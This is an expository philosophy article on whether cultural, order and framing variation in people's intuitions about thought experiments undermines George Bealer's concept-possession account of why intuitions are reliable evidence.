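# Variation in philosophical and moral intuitions as a challenge to concept-based accounts of their reliability

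## Intuitions about cases and the ways they vary

A person has an intuition, in the sense used here, when they consider a case or a claim and it seems to them that something is so, without their inferring it from anything else. Philosophers use intuitions as evidence. They describe a situation, often an invented one, ask whether a concept such as knowledge or wrongness applies in it, and count the answer for or against a theory. George Bealer and some other philosophers defend this practice by arguing that fully understanding a concept, which Bealer calls determinate possession, involves having mostly true intuitions, in good enough conditions, about when it applies. Since about 2001, experimental philosophers, who put such cases to people in surveys, have reported that the answers differ with culture and with the order and wording of the cases. Critics conclude that intuitions are less reliable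 than Bealer's account implies. Both the extent of the variation and its bearing on that account are disputed.

### The method of cases

In the method of cases, philosophers test theories against intuitions about described situations. Bealer illustrates it in *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998) with the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Someone drives for miles past what look like herds of sheep and comes to believe that there is a sheep in the pasture. The thousands of animals in view are actually white poodles, of a breed that looks just like sheep from that distance, but by chance one real sheep stands hidden among them. The belief is therefore true, and it is justified because everything looks normal. Bealer takes it to be intuitively obvious that the driver does not know that there is a sheep in the pasture. If so, a person can have a justified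 true belief without knowledge, and the definition is wrong. Such cases are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used two of them against the same definition in 1963.

The argument depends on the intuitions that such a situation could exist and that the driver in it would lack knowledge. The definition is a claim about what knowledge must be, so a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

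Judging a single case is one step in the procedure, which Bealer describes in idealized form. Philosophers collect intuitions, criticize them, build a theory that systematizes the survivors, test the theory against new intuitions, and repeat the process until little changes. Intuitions about particular cases carry much more weight than intuitions about general theories. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) start their criticism from the point that a procedure of this kind will yield significantly different conclusions about how people ought to form their beliefs if it is given significantly different intuitions.

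People mean different things by "intuition". For Bealer, it is a conscious episode in which something seems to be the case. This differs from belief, since a person can have either without the other. Bealer believes many mathematical theorems because he has seen the proofs, though they seem to him neither true nor false. Conversely, the naive comprehension axiom, which says that any condition picks out the set of things that meet it, still seems true to him, although he knows it leads to contradictions and does not believe it. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other after you have measured them and found them equal. Bealer also distinguishes intuitions from hunches, such as a guess about which hand holds a coin, and from memories, such as remembering that 25 squared is 625.

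Bealer is mainly interested in a narrower class, which he calls rational intuitions, that present their content as necessary. For example, it seems to us that a statement must imply the denial of its own denial. We also expect a house to fall when someone digs away the ground beneath it, but it does not seem to us that it *must* fall, so Bealer calls this expectation a physical intuition. He also thinks that authority or intimidation can quickly shake a belief but will seldom do much to an intuition, such as the sense that a Gettier case is possible.

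Others use the word more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Lewis's remark that our intuitions "are simply opinions", which makes them beliefs like any others. Weinberg and colleagues define an intuition about knowledge as a spontaneous judgment about a specific case, for which the person may have no plausible justification. A survey can use this definition because it collects verdicts, such as a tick beside "really knows" or "only believes". The tick doesn't establish whether the person had a seeming of Bealer's sort, and he thought psychologists had not yet tried to test this.

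### Cases that recur

In Saul Kripke's Gödel case, a thought experiment about names, the only thing John has heard about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. But a man called Schmidt actually proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who stole it? *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (Machery, Mallon and colleagues, 2004) explains how two theories of reference answer this question differently. On the descriptivist theory, a name refers to whoever best fits the description that speakers associate with it, so John is talking about Schmidt. On Kripke's causal-historical theory, a name refers to the person it was originally given to, and speakers who pick it up from one another continue to refer to that person, so John is talking about Gödel. Kripke thought the second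 answer was plainly right, and most philosophers agree.

In Keith Lehrer's Truetemp case, a man acquires a perfect sense of temperature without knowing that he has it. In the version that Weinberg and colleagues used, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his temperature estimates are always right. Some weeks later he believes, correctly and with no other evidence, that his room is at 71 degrees. If Charles does not know that the room is at 71 degrees, the case is a counterexample to reliabilism about knowledge, the theory that a true belief counts as knowledge when a sufficiently reliable process produced it.

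The trolley cases concern moral intuitions. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to shove a hiker with a heavy backpack off a footbridge into the trolley's path. According to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *How subtly do philosophers analyze* (2013), orthodox opinion is that flipping the switch is permissible and pushing the hiker is not. A third version, Drop, replaces the push with a trap door, which removes the physical contact but keeps the hiker's death as the means of rescue. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers who accept it have a reason to treat Push and Drop alike and Switch differently.

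The rescue choice comes from a psychology paper, Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which asked people to imagine a disease outbreak that will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One program will save 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths. The certain program now meant 400 deaths, and the risky one meant either no deaths, with a probability of one in three, or 600. Every option saves 200 people on average, and the certain program is the same in both wordings. Researchers usually call this the Asian disease problem, after a phrase in the original text.

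### Four kinds of variation

Answers to these cases may differ between cultures, age groups, genders and social classes. Weinberg and colleagues began by looking for this demographic variation. Machery and colleagues explain that it troubles philosophers who rely on intuitions because, if groups differ systematically, someone has to say whose intuitions count.

Answers may also differ within a group, depending on individuals' temperament or habits of thought. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, treat personality as a seemingly irrelevant influence on philosophical intuitions. Reflectiveness is less clearly irrelevant. It is often measured with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and people who resist those answers might also judge philosophical cases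 more carefully. A difference between reflective and unreflective people's answers could therefore indicate that one group judges better, which a difference between outgoing and shy people's answers could hardly do.

An order effect is a change in someone's verdict on a case caused by which case came before it. For instance, a person might judge Switch more harshly after reading Push than before. A framing effect is a change in verdict caused by redescribing a case without changing the relevant facts, as with "saved" and "die" in the rescue choice. Some authors, including Demaree-Cotton (2014) in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, count order as a kind of frame. The distinction is useful because an earlier case can give a reader something new to think about, while a mere change of wording should not.

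Related to these four possibilities, people may answer the same question differently on another day. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong 2022) describes this as relatively neglected. Psychologists have also looked for effects of the surroundings, such as sitting at a dirty desk, but according to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, more recent research shows that these effects do not occur.

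Disagreement between people can have several explanations. If two people give opposite answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong, but one may have understood the case better or thought about it longer. They may instead mean different things by the key word, in which case both can be right. Eklund, in *Intuitions, Conceptual Engineering, and Conceptual Fixed Points*, finds the latter explanation natural for a community whose intuitions about "water" differ from ours, but not for a community that sees nothing wrong with pushing the man off the bridge.

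Intuitions can be stable across groups and still often be wrong, because people within each group may disagree. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, gives the example of free will in a deterministic universe, where earlier events settle everything that happens later. If people split evenly over whether free will is possible there, about half of them are mistaken whichever answer is correct, even if every culture splits in the same way.

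When one person's verdict depends on how a case is worded, most of those explanations no longer apply, because she has the same concepts, education and facts about the case under either wording. Demaree-Cotton illustrates the problem with a version of Switch that researchers have worded in terms of saving the five or of killing the one. Someone who judges that turning the trolley is wrong under the "kill" wording is committed to its being wrong under the "save" wording too, just as she is committed to its being wrong when described in a Scottish accent. Yet if she had read the "save" wording, she might have judged that turning the trolley is not wrong. The two judgments contradict each other, so she can be right under at most one of the wordings. We can establish this without settling whether turning the trolley is wrong, which is a considerable advantage in ethics, where people disagree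 about the answers. Demaree-Cotton says that a frame determines a belief when the person would have formed a contrary belief if only the frame had changed.

The argument is strongest for effects of wording and for judgments that are true or false. When the order of cases affects a judgment, a defender can reply that the earlier case taught the reader something. In the rescue choice, a person who thinks the two programs equally good can pick the certain one on one occasion and the risky one on another without contradicting herself, though it would still be odd for the word "die" to decide her choice. Even for wording, showing that frames sometimes determine beliefs is not enough to show that the beliefs are unreliable. As Demaree-Cotton insists, their reliability depends on how likely frames are to determine them.

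### Reading the numbers

Demaree-Cotton explains the statistics with an invented example. Suppose that 90% of the people who read version A of a case call the act right, but only 20% of those who read version B do. The difference is 70 percentage points (90 minus 20). She interprets this as a 70% chance that a randomly chosen person's verdict would have been different under the other version.

That figure is an average. Of every 100 people who read version A, 90 said "right", and on her reasoning 70 of those 90 (78%) would have switched under version B, while the ten who said "wrong" would have kept their answer. Her reading also assumes that nobody would have switched from "wrong" under A to "right" under B. If some people would have, their switches partly cancel out the others, and the true share of switchers in this example could be as high as 90%. With a difference of zero, the share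 could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Some researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an answer are the number of people who give it divided by the number who do not. The odds are 90/10, or 9, for version A and 20/80, or 0.25, for version B, so the odds ratio is 9/0.25, or 36. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The same difference in percentage points gives a larger ratio near 0% or 100% than near 50%. For example, a rise from 50% to 59% gives a ratio of about 1.4, while a rise from 90% to 99% gives 11. A large ratio can therefore reflect a modest difference in the percentage of people who give an answer.

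Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one that large if there were no real effect. The usual threshold is 5%, so a team that makes twenty comparisons where there is no real effect should expect about one to come out significant. Significance depends on the number of people studied as well as the size of the difference. A gap between 50% and 52% is significant with ten thousand people in each group, but a gap between 40% and 60% is not significant with twenty in each. A nonsignificant result from a study that small therefore doesn't rule out a large effect.

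Finally, studies differ in whether each participant sees one version of a case or both. In a between-subject design, each participant gets one version and the researchers compare the groups, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their two wordings. In a within-subject design, each participant answers both versions, so the researchers can count how many people switch. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subject designs alone cannot give an accurate estimate of how far framing changes moral judgments, for much the reason just given about people who move in opposite directions. But participants who answer both versions may notice the resemblance and make their answers match. Seeing two cases side by side can also change the judgment itself. In the experiments in *Moral preference reversals*, people ranked some pairs of acts one way when they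 rated each act separately and the other way when they compared them directly.

Studies of order effects combine within-subject and between-subject designs. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman showed every participant Switch and one of the other two trolley cases, but varied the order between participants, so they measured the order effect by comparing different people. They asked for ratings from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). On this scale, the average can shift by half a point without anyone moving from approval to disapproval.

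## How possessing a concept is supposed to make intuitions reliable

Bealer defends the use of intuitions as evidence in two stages. He first argues that a basic source of evidence must have a certain necessary link to the truth, a view he calls modal reliabilism. Bealer (1996) presents this stage separately. He then argues that intuitions have such a link because having it is part of fully understanding a concept. He had held this since 1987 but could not explain full understanding without circularity until about ten years later. He aims to show that philosophers could in principle answer most of the answerable central questions of philosophy without relying substantively on science, though perhaps only beings in better cognitive conditions than ours could do so.

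### Modal reliabilism

Bealer thinks that people who deny that intuitions are evidence undermine their own position. Suppose an empiricist holds that only experience is evidence, and that a theory is justified only if it belongs to the simplest overall theory that explains this evidence, namely natural science. Bealer (1999), in *A Theory of the A Priori*, replies that these principles are unjustified by their own standard, because they contain words such as "justified" and "evidence", which do not occur in the simplest formulation of natural science and which nobody can define within it. Bealer assumes that any explanation of why intuitions are evidence must involve a link to the truth.

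A source of evidence can be unreliable. If everyone around you lied systematically and you could not find out, their testimony would still give you reasons to believe what they said. Bealer therefore requires reliability only of basic sources, whose status as evidence does not depend on any other source. He recognizes two of them, intuition and phenomenal experience (how things feel or appear to us). Testimony counts as evidence when it is reliable according to the best theory based on those two.

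Intuitions are fallible, since the naive comprehension axiom seems true but is false. Bealer argues that their link to the truth must still be necessary, so that it would hold whatever the laws of nature were. In his view, reliability that depends only on the laws of nature does not make a guess evidence. He imagines a creature that makes guesses about very difficult mathematical truths. Far cleverer beings on a distant planet have proved these truths and prompt the guesses by telepathy, and a law of nature ensures that the guesses are never wrong. The creature knows nothing about these beings. If it guesses that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, it has no evidence for the theorem, although its guesses are perfectly reliable. Bealer adds that the same would be true if such guesses had helped the creature's ancestors to survive.

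In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, Bealer looks for the weakest necessary link between a source's deliverances and the truth that would count intuition and experience as basic sources of evidence but exclude guessing. He thinks it would be enough to require that everything a source delivers be true for someone in ideal cognitive conditions, but that a weaker requirement will do. On his final version, a source is basic if and only if there are cognitive conditions of some suitably high quality such that, necessarily, if someone in those conditions built a theory from what the source delivers, the theory would correctly assess most of those deliverances as true or false. Cognitive conditions include intelligence, attentiveness, memory and constancy.

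This guarantee requires only that the theory's verdicts on the intuitions be mostly correct, so a theory that rightly rejected many of the intuitions could still qualify. Bealer says "most" to leave room for paradoxes that nobody can resolve and for the occasional intuition that comes from an incomplete understanding. He argues elsewhere that philosophers can in principle find and remove mistaken intuitions about possibility by a priori argument.

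Bealer thinks humans can approach the required conditions only by working together, perhaps over generations, and may never get close enough. But he thinks we come fairly close on elementary matters, such as simple concrete cases, and he regards people's general agreement about these as one of the most impressive facts about human cognition. He holds that no experiment could refute the necessary link, but surveys can check whether people agree about elementary matters.

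### Nominal and determinate possession

Bealer still has to explain why intuitions are linked to the truth in this way. The logician Kurt Gödel treated mathematical intuition as a kind of perception without the senses, which many people find mysterious. In *Concept Possession*, Bealer (1998) thinks it is simpler to explain the link by what it takes to understand a concept.

People can think with a concept that they do not fully understand. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so nobody could have it there. He still has a belief about arthritis, so he has what Bealer calls nominal possession of the concept, which means having beliefs, desires or other attitudes that involve it. Another of Burge's characters has a gap in his understanding rather than an error, because he does not know whether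 a contract has to be in writing. We also credit animals and small children with beliefs involving our concepts, sometimes only because that is how we usually describe them.

Someone possesses a concept determinately if he possesses it nominally, without such errors or gaps, and not merely because others describe him as having it. Nominal possession guarantees little about intuitions. For example, Burge's patient may well have the false intuition that arthritis in the thigh is possible.

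Bealer thinks someone could possess moral concepts determinately. His list of the central concepts of philosophy includes goodness, duty and the virtues, alongside knowledge, causation and truth, and he says it would be ad hoc to deny that most of them can be possessed determinately. His support for this is itself an intuition, and he gives no separate argument for the moral concepts. He also does not say that anyone has yet achieved determinate possession.

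Other philosophers had tied intuition or a priori knowledge to the possession of concepts before Bealer published this analysis. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke states what it takes to possess particular concepts or families of concepts. To possess the concept of conjunction, for example, a thinker must find certain inferences compelling, such as the one from "p and q" to "p". Bealer objects that this piecemeal method does not provide a general account of concept possession. In a 1998 paper, Alvin Goldman and Joel Pust explain the evidential value of intuitions by the possession of concepts, but do not analyze possession. Bealer finds their argument for this kind of explanation convincing and tries to supply the missing analysis.

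### The multigon example

A woman starts to use a new word, "multigon", in her journal. She never defines it. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and chiliagons (figures with a thousand sides), but the question of whether triangles and rectangles are multigons has happened never to come up. Bealer supposes that the word expresses a definite concept, that she possesses this concept determinately, and that the property of being a multigon is one of these two:

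- being a closed, straight-sided plane figure;
- being a closed, straight-sided plane figure with five or more sides.

Everything she has written so far fits both. Bealer's desk dictionary gave both under "polygon".

One day she asks herself whether a triangle or a rectangle could be a multigon. She is intelligent and attentive, her memory is good, and nothing distracts her. If being a multigon is just being a closed, straight-sided plane figure, Bealer thinks, it will seem to her that a triangle could be one. If a multigon must have five or more sides, it will seem to her that a triangle could not be one. If her intuition went the wrong way, or she had none, Bealer thinks we should conclude either that she did not possess a determinate concept or that her cognitive conditions were not normal.

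One question is what made her word stand for one property rather than the other before she had thought about triangles. A handout for a philosophy course, *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), raises the question of whether introducing the word through use helps Bealer or merely obscures the main issue. Perhaps her verdict on triangles settles what "multigon" means from then on. She would then be bound to get it right, but only as someone naming a boat is bound to get the name right. The example helps Bealer only if the word already had a meaning that settled whether triangles count. He assumes that it did, since he believes that concepts exist independently of anyone's mind and that her word already expressed a particular one.

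Bealer uses another invented word, "chromic", to explain why possession depends on the intuitions a person could have and not on those she actually has. A woman applies "chromic" to red, blue, purple and other shades of color, but not to black or white. She has never seen gray. The word may cover every color except black and white, or it may exclude gray as well. She cannot even consider whether gray is chromic until she sees it, but Bealer thinks she may already understand the concept fully. He then supposes a law of nature under which any attempt to let her see gray ends in coma and death. She will now never have the intuition that would settle the question, though her understanding is no worse than before. On his view, possession therefore depends on whether she, or someone in exactly the same epistemic situation, could have that intuition, in a sense of "could" that is not limited by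 the laws of nature.

The same holds for limits on intelligence. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, describes a tribe whose members fall asleep whenever anyone asks them to consider certain questions about their language. He thinks they would answer correctly if drugs or surgery cured this, and that they already understand the sentences in question before any cure.

### A priori stability

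These examples suggest a simple analysis, on which you possess a concept determinately if your intuitions would correctly settle what the corresponding property is. The test questions concern property identities, such as "being a multigon is the same property as being a closed, straight-sided plane figure". Bealer rejects this analysis because the intuitions a person would have depend on which questions she asks herself, how good her cognitive conditions are, and which psychological laws happen to hold. If the questions are hard and her abilities are modest, she may often be wrong.

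He replaces "would" with what a person could settle by repeating the method of cases, acquiring new concepts where she can. Her verdict may change as she does so. At first, for instance, it might seem to her that a barber could shave all and only those who do not shave themselves. With more intelligence, she might see at once that this is impossible, since the barber would have to shave himself if and only if he did not.

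The process can improve in two respects: the level of the person's cognitive conditions, *l*, and her stock of concepts, *c*, which Bealer calls her conceptual repertory. A person settles with a priori stability that a proposition *p* is true if there are some *l* and *c* that meet two conditions:

1. At level *l* and with repertory *c*, she tries to elicit intuitions bearing on *p* and seeks a theory that systematizes them, and the theory affirms *p*.
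2. Necessarily, if she does the same at any level higher than *l* and with any repertory that includes *c* and more, the resulting theory also affirms *p*.

She must understand *p* in the same way throughout. Bealer draws this as a graph with repertories along one axis and levels along the other. The verdict is the same at every point above and to the right of (*c*, *l*). One level is higher than another only if it is better in every relevant respect, so he does not have to compare a good memory with a quick mind. In 1999, he changed the second condition to cover levels at least as high as *l* and repertories that include *c*, so the verdict must also stay the same when only one of the two improves.

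Nobody could confirm by observation that a verdict is stable in this sense, because the second condition covers every possible improvement. Philosophers might still reject a verdict they have accepted for two thousand years if they acquired a concept that nobody has thought of yet. The definition of stability also doesn't require a verdict to be true. If Burge's patient continued to misunderstand arthritis in the same way, he might reach the same false verdict at every level.

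### Correctness and completeness

Bealer therefore defines determinate understanding as the way of understanding propositions that links stability with truth. A person possesses a concept determinately if she has this kind of understanding of at least one proposition that involves the concept. Because Bealer defines a way of understanding in general, instead of possession of one concept at a time, he also doesn't have to say how many mistakes about related concepts a person can make before she no longer understands a particular concept.

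The link has two directions, correctness and completeness. Correctness means that if someone who understands a proposition in this way could settle with a priori stability that it is true, then it is true. Completeness, in Bealer's first version, means that if a property identity is true, then someone who understands it in this way could settle with a priori stability that it is true. In both cases, it is enough if a counterpart of the person, someone in exactly the same epistemic situation, could settle this. Correctness is supposed to explain why a priori intuitions are reliable, and completeness is supposed to explain how much they cover.

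Completeness in this form is too demanding, because nobody could discover by reflection alone that water is H2O. Bealer uses the example of Twin Earth, an imaginary planet that looks like ours but has lakes full of a different substance, XYZ. If you fully understand the concept of water, it should seem to you that XYZ would not be water if all the water here is H2O. You should also be able to work out that some statement of the same kind as "water is H2O" could be true of the corresponding stuff on such a planet. Bealer therefore weakens the requirement, so that you need only be able to settle that some such counterpart of "water is H2O" is true.

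This test by itself is too weak. Putnam could not tell a beech from an elm, yet he would pass it if he knew what general kind of thing they were. Bealer adds that people with determinate understanding can keep learning truths without ever losing that understanding. A defective understanding cannot last through unlimited learning, since Burge's patient, for example, could not go on misunderstanding arthritis after learning enough about it.

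Most philosophical concepts do not need the weaker test. Bealer holds that, unlike the meaning of "water", the meaning of words such as "know", "good", "fair" and "ought" does not depend on the speaker's surroundings, so the original, demanding form of completeness applies to them. For example, anyone who fully understood the concepts of being a person's duty and being the act with the best consequences could in principle, given good enough conditions, establish from intuitions alone whether these are the same property. That would settle one of the oldest disputes in ethics.

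Bealer accepts that some people may find this hard to believe about very difficult questions, such as the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. He says that if no possible thinker could reach a stable answer to it, we should conclude that the concept of a set, or of membership in one, is not completely determinate for us. He allows that determinate possession may come in degrees and says that his analysis describes complete possession. Vague concepts may also leave some questions without a definite answer, and he expects intuitions to reflect that.

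### Objections to the analysis

In a 1998 exchange with Bealer, the commentator Kim objected that, on this account, possessing a concept would require intuitions about how it relates to every other concept. Bealer replied that the requirement applies only to propositions the person already fully understands, and that even then it need only be possible for her to settle them.

David Sosa proposed a counterexample based on Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows the science of color but has never seen red. Perhaps she could meet Bealer's conditions without fully understanding what seeing red is like. Bealer answers that, with her current understanding, Mary could not settle whether seeing red is like *this*, where "this" refers to the experience of seeing red.

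Kim, Sosa and another commentator, Orlando, also suggested that someone might fully understand a concept and still lack the intuitions. Bealer replies that we can suppose this person is as intelligent as anyone could be, and that if she still has no intuitions, the best explanation is that she does not fully understand the concept. This reply protects the analysis from the counterexample but makes the analysis hard to use. Whenever a person's intuitions fail to match the truth, Bealer can blame either her conditions or her understanding. We cannot tell whose intuitions to trust unless we have some other way of telling who fully understands a concept.

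The same critics asked why the analysis refers to intuitions when beliefs might be enough. Bealer answers that on many questions the intuition comes before the belief. Most students have never considered whether "Necessarily, the number of planets is greater than seven" has two readings. It is false if it means that there could not have been fewer planets, and true if it is about the number of planets there actually are. When a teacher asks, good students see both readings and only then come to believe that there are two. This supports his order of explanation, though he concedes that an analysis in terms of belief alone might also be correct.

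*A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* raises a more serious worry about what it means to build a theory from a source's deliverances. If any theory counts, a bad one could get most of its verdicts wrong even in the best conditions. If only the right kind of theory counts, the definition takes for granted the reasoning and intuition that people use to build good theories, even though it was supposed to explain why intuition is evidence. Bealer can partly answer this by saying that people in sufficiently good conditions are rational and will eventually theorize well. He also admits that any argument for the reliability of intuition must use intuitions, but he does not think this circle is vicious, because he believes no coherent theory of knowledge can do without them.

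According to the same handout, it is unclear whether the analysis of concepts yields the link that modal reliabilism requires. I think this doubt is justified. Modal reliabilism requires some level of cognitive conditions at which most of a theory's verdicts are correct. The correctness condition implies that a verdict is true if no improvement in those conditions could overturn it. But different verdicts could become stable at different levels, and there might be no level at which most of them are stable. Bealer therefore needs a further argument to get from the correctness condition to modal reliabilism.

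*Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy* (Synthese, 2010) objects that even a correct theory of determinate possession would not show that critical reflection on intuitions can answer the central questions of philosophy. It also concludes that the theory itself faces serious problems. Bealer's argument has a gap here, because completeness covers property identities and many philosophical questions are not about those. In 1999, Bealer argued that anyone who could establish the identities would also have to establish more general principles, from which the remaining a priori answers should follow. He claimed only that this "would seem" to be so and did not prove it.

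Finally, philosophers want to know whether they can rely on the intuitions they have now. According to the handout, Bealer holds roughly that our intuitions about moral permissibility are evidence if and only if they are reliable, and that they are reliable if and only if we fully understand moral permissibility. This is little help to someone who wonders whether she fully understands it. It would not help Bealer to say that people may understand it one day, because he supports his own analysis with his present intuitions about evidence and about the woman with her multigons. His best reply is that understanding and cognitive conditions both come in degrees, and that we can rely on our intuitions to the extent that we approach the ideal, but he does not say how to measure how close we are.

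## How variation counts against the guarantee, and whether experiments can refute it

Bealer's guarantee covers people who fully understand a concept and are in good enough cognitive conditions. Surveys record what students and passers-by answered on one occasion. To use the surveys against the guarantee, a critic has to connect the two, for instance like this:

1. People's verdicts on many philosophical cases vary a good deal with their culture, with the order of the cases or with the wording.
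2. Culture, order and wording make no difference to which verdict is right.
3. If verdicts vary this much for reasons that make no difference to the right answer, they are not mostly true.
4. The verdicts express people's intuitions about the case that the researchers had in mind.
5. The people who gave the verdicts fully understood the concept and were in good enough cognitive conditions.
6. If Bealer's account is correct, the intuitions of such people about when the concept applies are mostly true.
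7. Therefore Bealer's account is incorrect.

Experiments have to settle premise 1. Premise 2 is hard to deny when only the wording varies, but it is less secure for order and culture, because people can learn from an earlier case and two cultures may mean different things by the same word. Premise 6 slightly simplifies Bealer's view, since his guarantee strictly covers a theory built from the intuitions, not the intuitions themselves.

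Premise 5 is the weakest. No survey has established it, and Bealer does not claim that anyone yet understands a philosophical concept fully. He can always blame false intuitions on poor understanding or poor conditions, and in *The Origins of Modal Error* (2004) he adds a third possible cause, some other interference that perhaps nobody can yet foresee. He can therefore accept that people's verdicts are often false and argue from the truth of his account that premise 5 is false.

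### What the critics may be trying to show

Most critics want philosophers to stop relying on intuitions that vary, and they do not need premise 5 to argue for that. Egler, in *Who's Afraid of Cognitive Diversity?*, examines the most detailed version of their case, from Edouard Machery's 2017 book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*. Machery measures reliability by the chance that an intuition picked at random is correct. He argues that, on a typical case from the experiments, about half of all people have one intuition and about half have the contrary one. The two intuitions cannot both be right, so one picked at random is about as likely to be false as true. He expects the same of untested cases and concludes that philosophers should suspend judgment about any case that is not a known exception. His inference about untested cases is open to question, because researchers may have picked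 cases they expected to divide people.

Even if intuitions are often false, we may be able to tell which ones are true. Egler imagines a laboratory that buys 100 microscopes of type A and 100 of type B. A molecule looks round through the type A microscopes and oval through the type B microscopes. A microscope picked at random has only a 50% chance of showing the right shape. But the supplier then reports that the type B lenses distort round objects, so the laboratory no longer has any reason to distrust type A.

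Before the supplier's report, though, the laboratory could not tell which type to believe. In another of Egler's examples, a philosopher in the same position defends a theory of knowledge with an intuition that she and others in her culture find self-evidently correct, although people elsewhere have the contrary intuition. She can't use the strength of her intuition to tell which is right, because that strength seems to depend on where she grew up. Egler thinks psychologists can sometimes help by finding that one group's answers come from a misunderstanding of the case. Where they have found no such misunderstanding, Egler allows that the disagreement may count against both groups' intuitions.

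A critic might instead conclude from people's mistakes that they do not determinately possess the concepts. That conclusion is compatible with Bealer's account, and drawing it relies on something like the account, because it assumes that full understanding would have prevented the mistakes. To refute the account, a critic needs premise 5, that these people do fully understand the concepts, and so cannot also use the same mistakes to show that they don't.

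### How much error a shift implies

Premise 3 raises a question of arithmetic. Suppose that researchers put a yes-or-no question about one case in two versions, and that the right answer is the same for both. A share *p* of people say "yes" to version 1, and a share *q* say "yes" to version 2. If "yes" is right, the error rates are 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. If "no" is right, they are *p* and *q*. Either way, the two error rates differ by |*p* − *q*|, the size of the gap between the shares. Neither rate can be below zero, so the larger one must be at least |*p* − *q*|, and the average of the two must be at least half of that:

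average error ≥ |*p* − *q*| / 2

Take invented figures of 80% for version 1 and 30% for version 2. The gap is 50 percentage points, so the average error is at least 25%. The true figure is higher, because people also disagree within each version:

| Right answer | Error in version 1 | Error in version 2 | Average error | Due to the shift | Due to disagreement within versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
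| Yes | 20% | 70% | 45% | 25 points | 20 points |
| No | 80% | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 30 points |

The last column is the error rate in whichever version people get right more often. If "yes" is right, for example, 20% get the case wrong even in version 1, and the shift to version 2 adds 25 points to the average error rate.

If 55% of people had said "yes" to both versions, with no shift, the average error would still have been 45% or 55%, because it depends only on how many people say "yes" overall. The shift matters because it shows that the versions affect people's answers, whereas a steady split of 55 to 45 might simply separate the people who understand the concept from those who do not. When researchers assign the versions at random, the two groups should understand the concept about equally well, so a gap of 50 points between them must come from the versions. Poor understanding may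 still make people easier to sway.

A similar bound holds for a single judge who answers both versions of many cases. If she gives contrary verdicts on a share *f* of the cases, exactly one of her two verdicts on each of those cases is wrong, so at least *f*/2 of all her verdicts are wrong. For example, if she switches on 20 of 100 cases, at least 20 of her 200 verdicts, or 10%, are wrong. On the other 80 cases she may be right both times or wrong both times, so her overall error rate could be anything from 10% to 90%, and if she never switched it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

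Neither |*p* − *q*|/2 nor *f*/2 can exceed 50%. Even if every person switched on every case, this would show only that half of their verdicts were false. A shift between two versions therefore cannot prove that most intuitions are false, and only in that extreme case can it prove that they are not mostly true. Critics who want to establish premise 3 from smaller shifts have to add the disagreement within each version, as Machery in effect does. Bealer says "most" without giving a figure.

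All of this assumes a single right answer. A borderline case may have none, so that verdicts about it are neither true nor false. If the two shares come from cultures that mean different things by the key word, "yes" may be right in one and "no" in the other. The error rates in the example would then be 20% and 30%, an average of 25%, whereas a shared concept would imply an average of at least 45%. The bound also doesn't apply directly to ratings, since moving from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale isn't a contradiction in the way that moving from "yes" to "no" is.

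### Four explanations open to a defender

Bealer can explain varying verdicts by saying that people understand the concept incompletely. Their misunderstanding may be lasting, like that of the patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, but it may also be temporary. Bealer introduces the temporary kind to explain some mistakes about what is possible, and compares it to a cold that a healthy patient happens to have on the day of his annual check-up. Just as the patient recovers without treatment, someone whose grasp of a concept has lapsed for the moment can find her mistakes by further reflection and argument, because her other intuitions are reliable enough to correct them. Temporary misunderstanding might fit the effects of wording, since it would be strange if a person understood wrongness fully whenever she read "save" but had a lasting misunderstanding of it whenever she read "kill".

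People's cognitive conditions may also be poor, for example because they are in a hurry or overlook a distinction. There are as many odd numbers as natural numbers, since each natural number *n* can be paired with the odd number 2*n* + 1, leaving none of either unpaired. Yet it can seem obvious that there are more natural numbers. Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, imagines a survey on this question and predicts that most students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would say that the numbers are equal, while most students at an art school would say that they are not. Nobody would take this difference as evidence against the mathematicians. But mathematicians can prove their answer, and philosophers have no comparable proof about the man with the perfect sense of temperature.

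People may also have different concepts, in which case both sides can be right. Egler describes two communities, one in a dangerous environment, where mistakes have serious consequences, and one in a comfortable one. Stefano takes a tin of chickpeas from the cupboard, wonders whether foreign spies have swapped its contents for stones, and says that he knows there are chickpeas in it. The first community denies that he knows this, and the second agrees with him. Egler argues that both communities are rational, since each has a standard for knowledge that suits its surroundings. But if they share a concept of knowledge, one of them is wrong about Stefano, however sensible its reasons. Both are right only if their standards are part of what they mean by "know".

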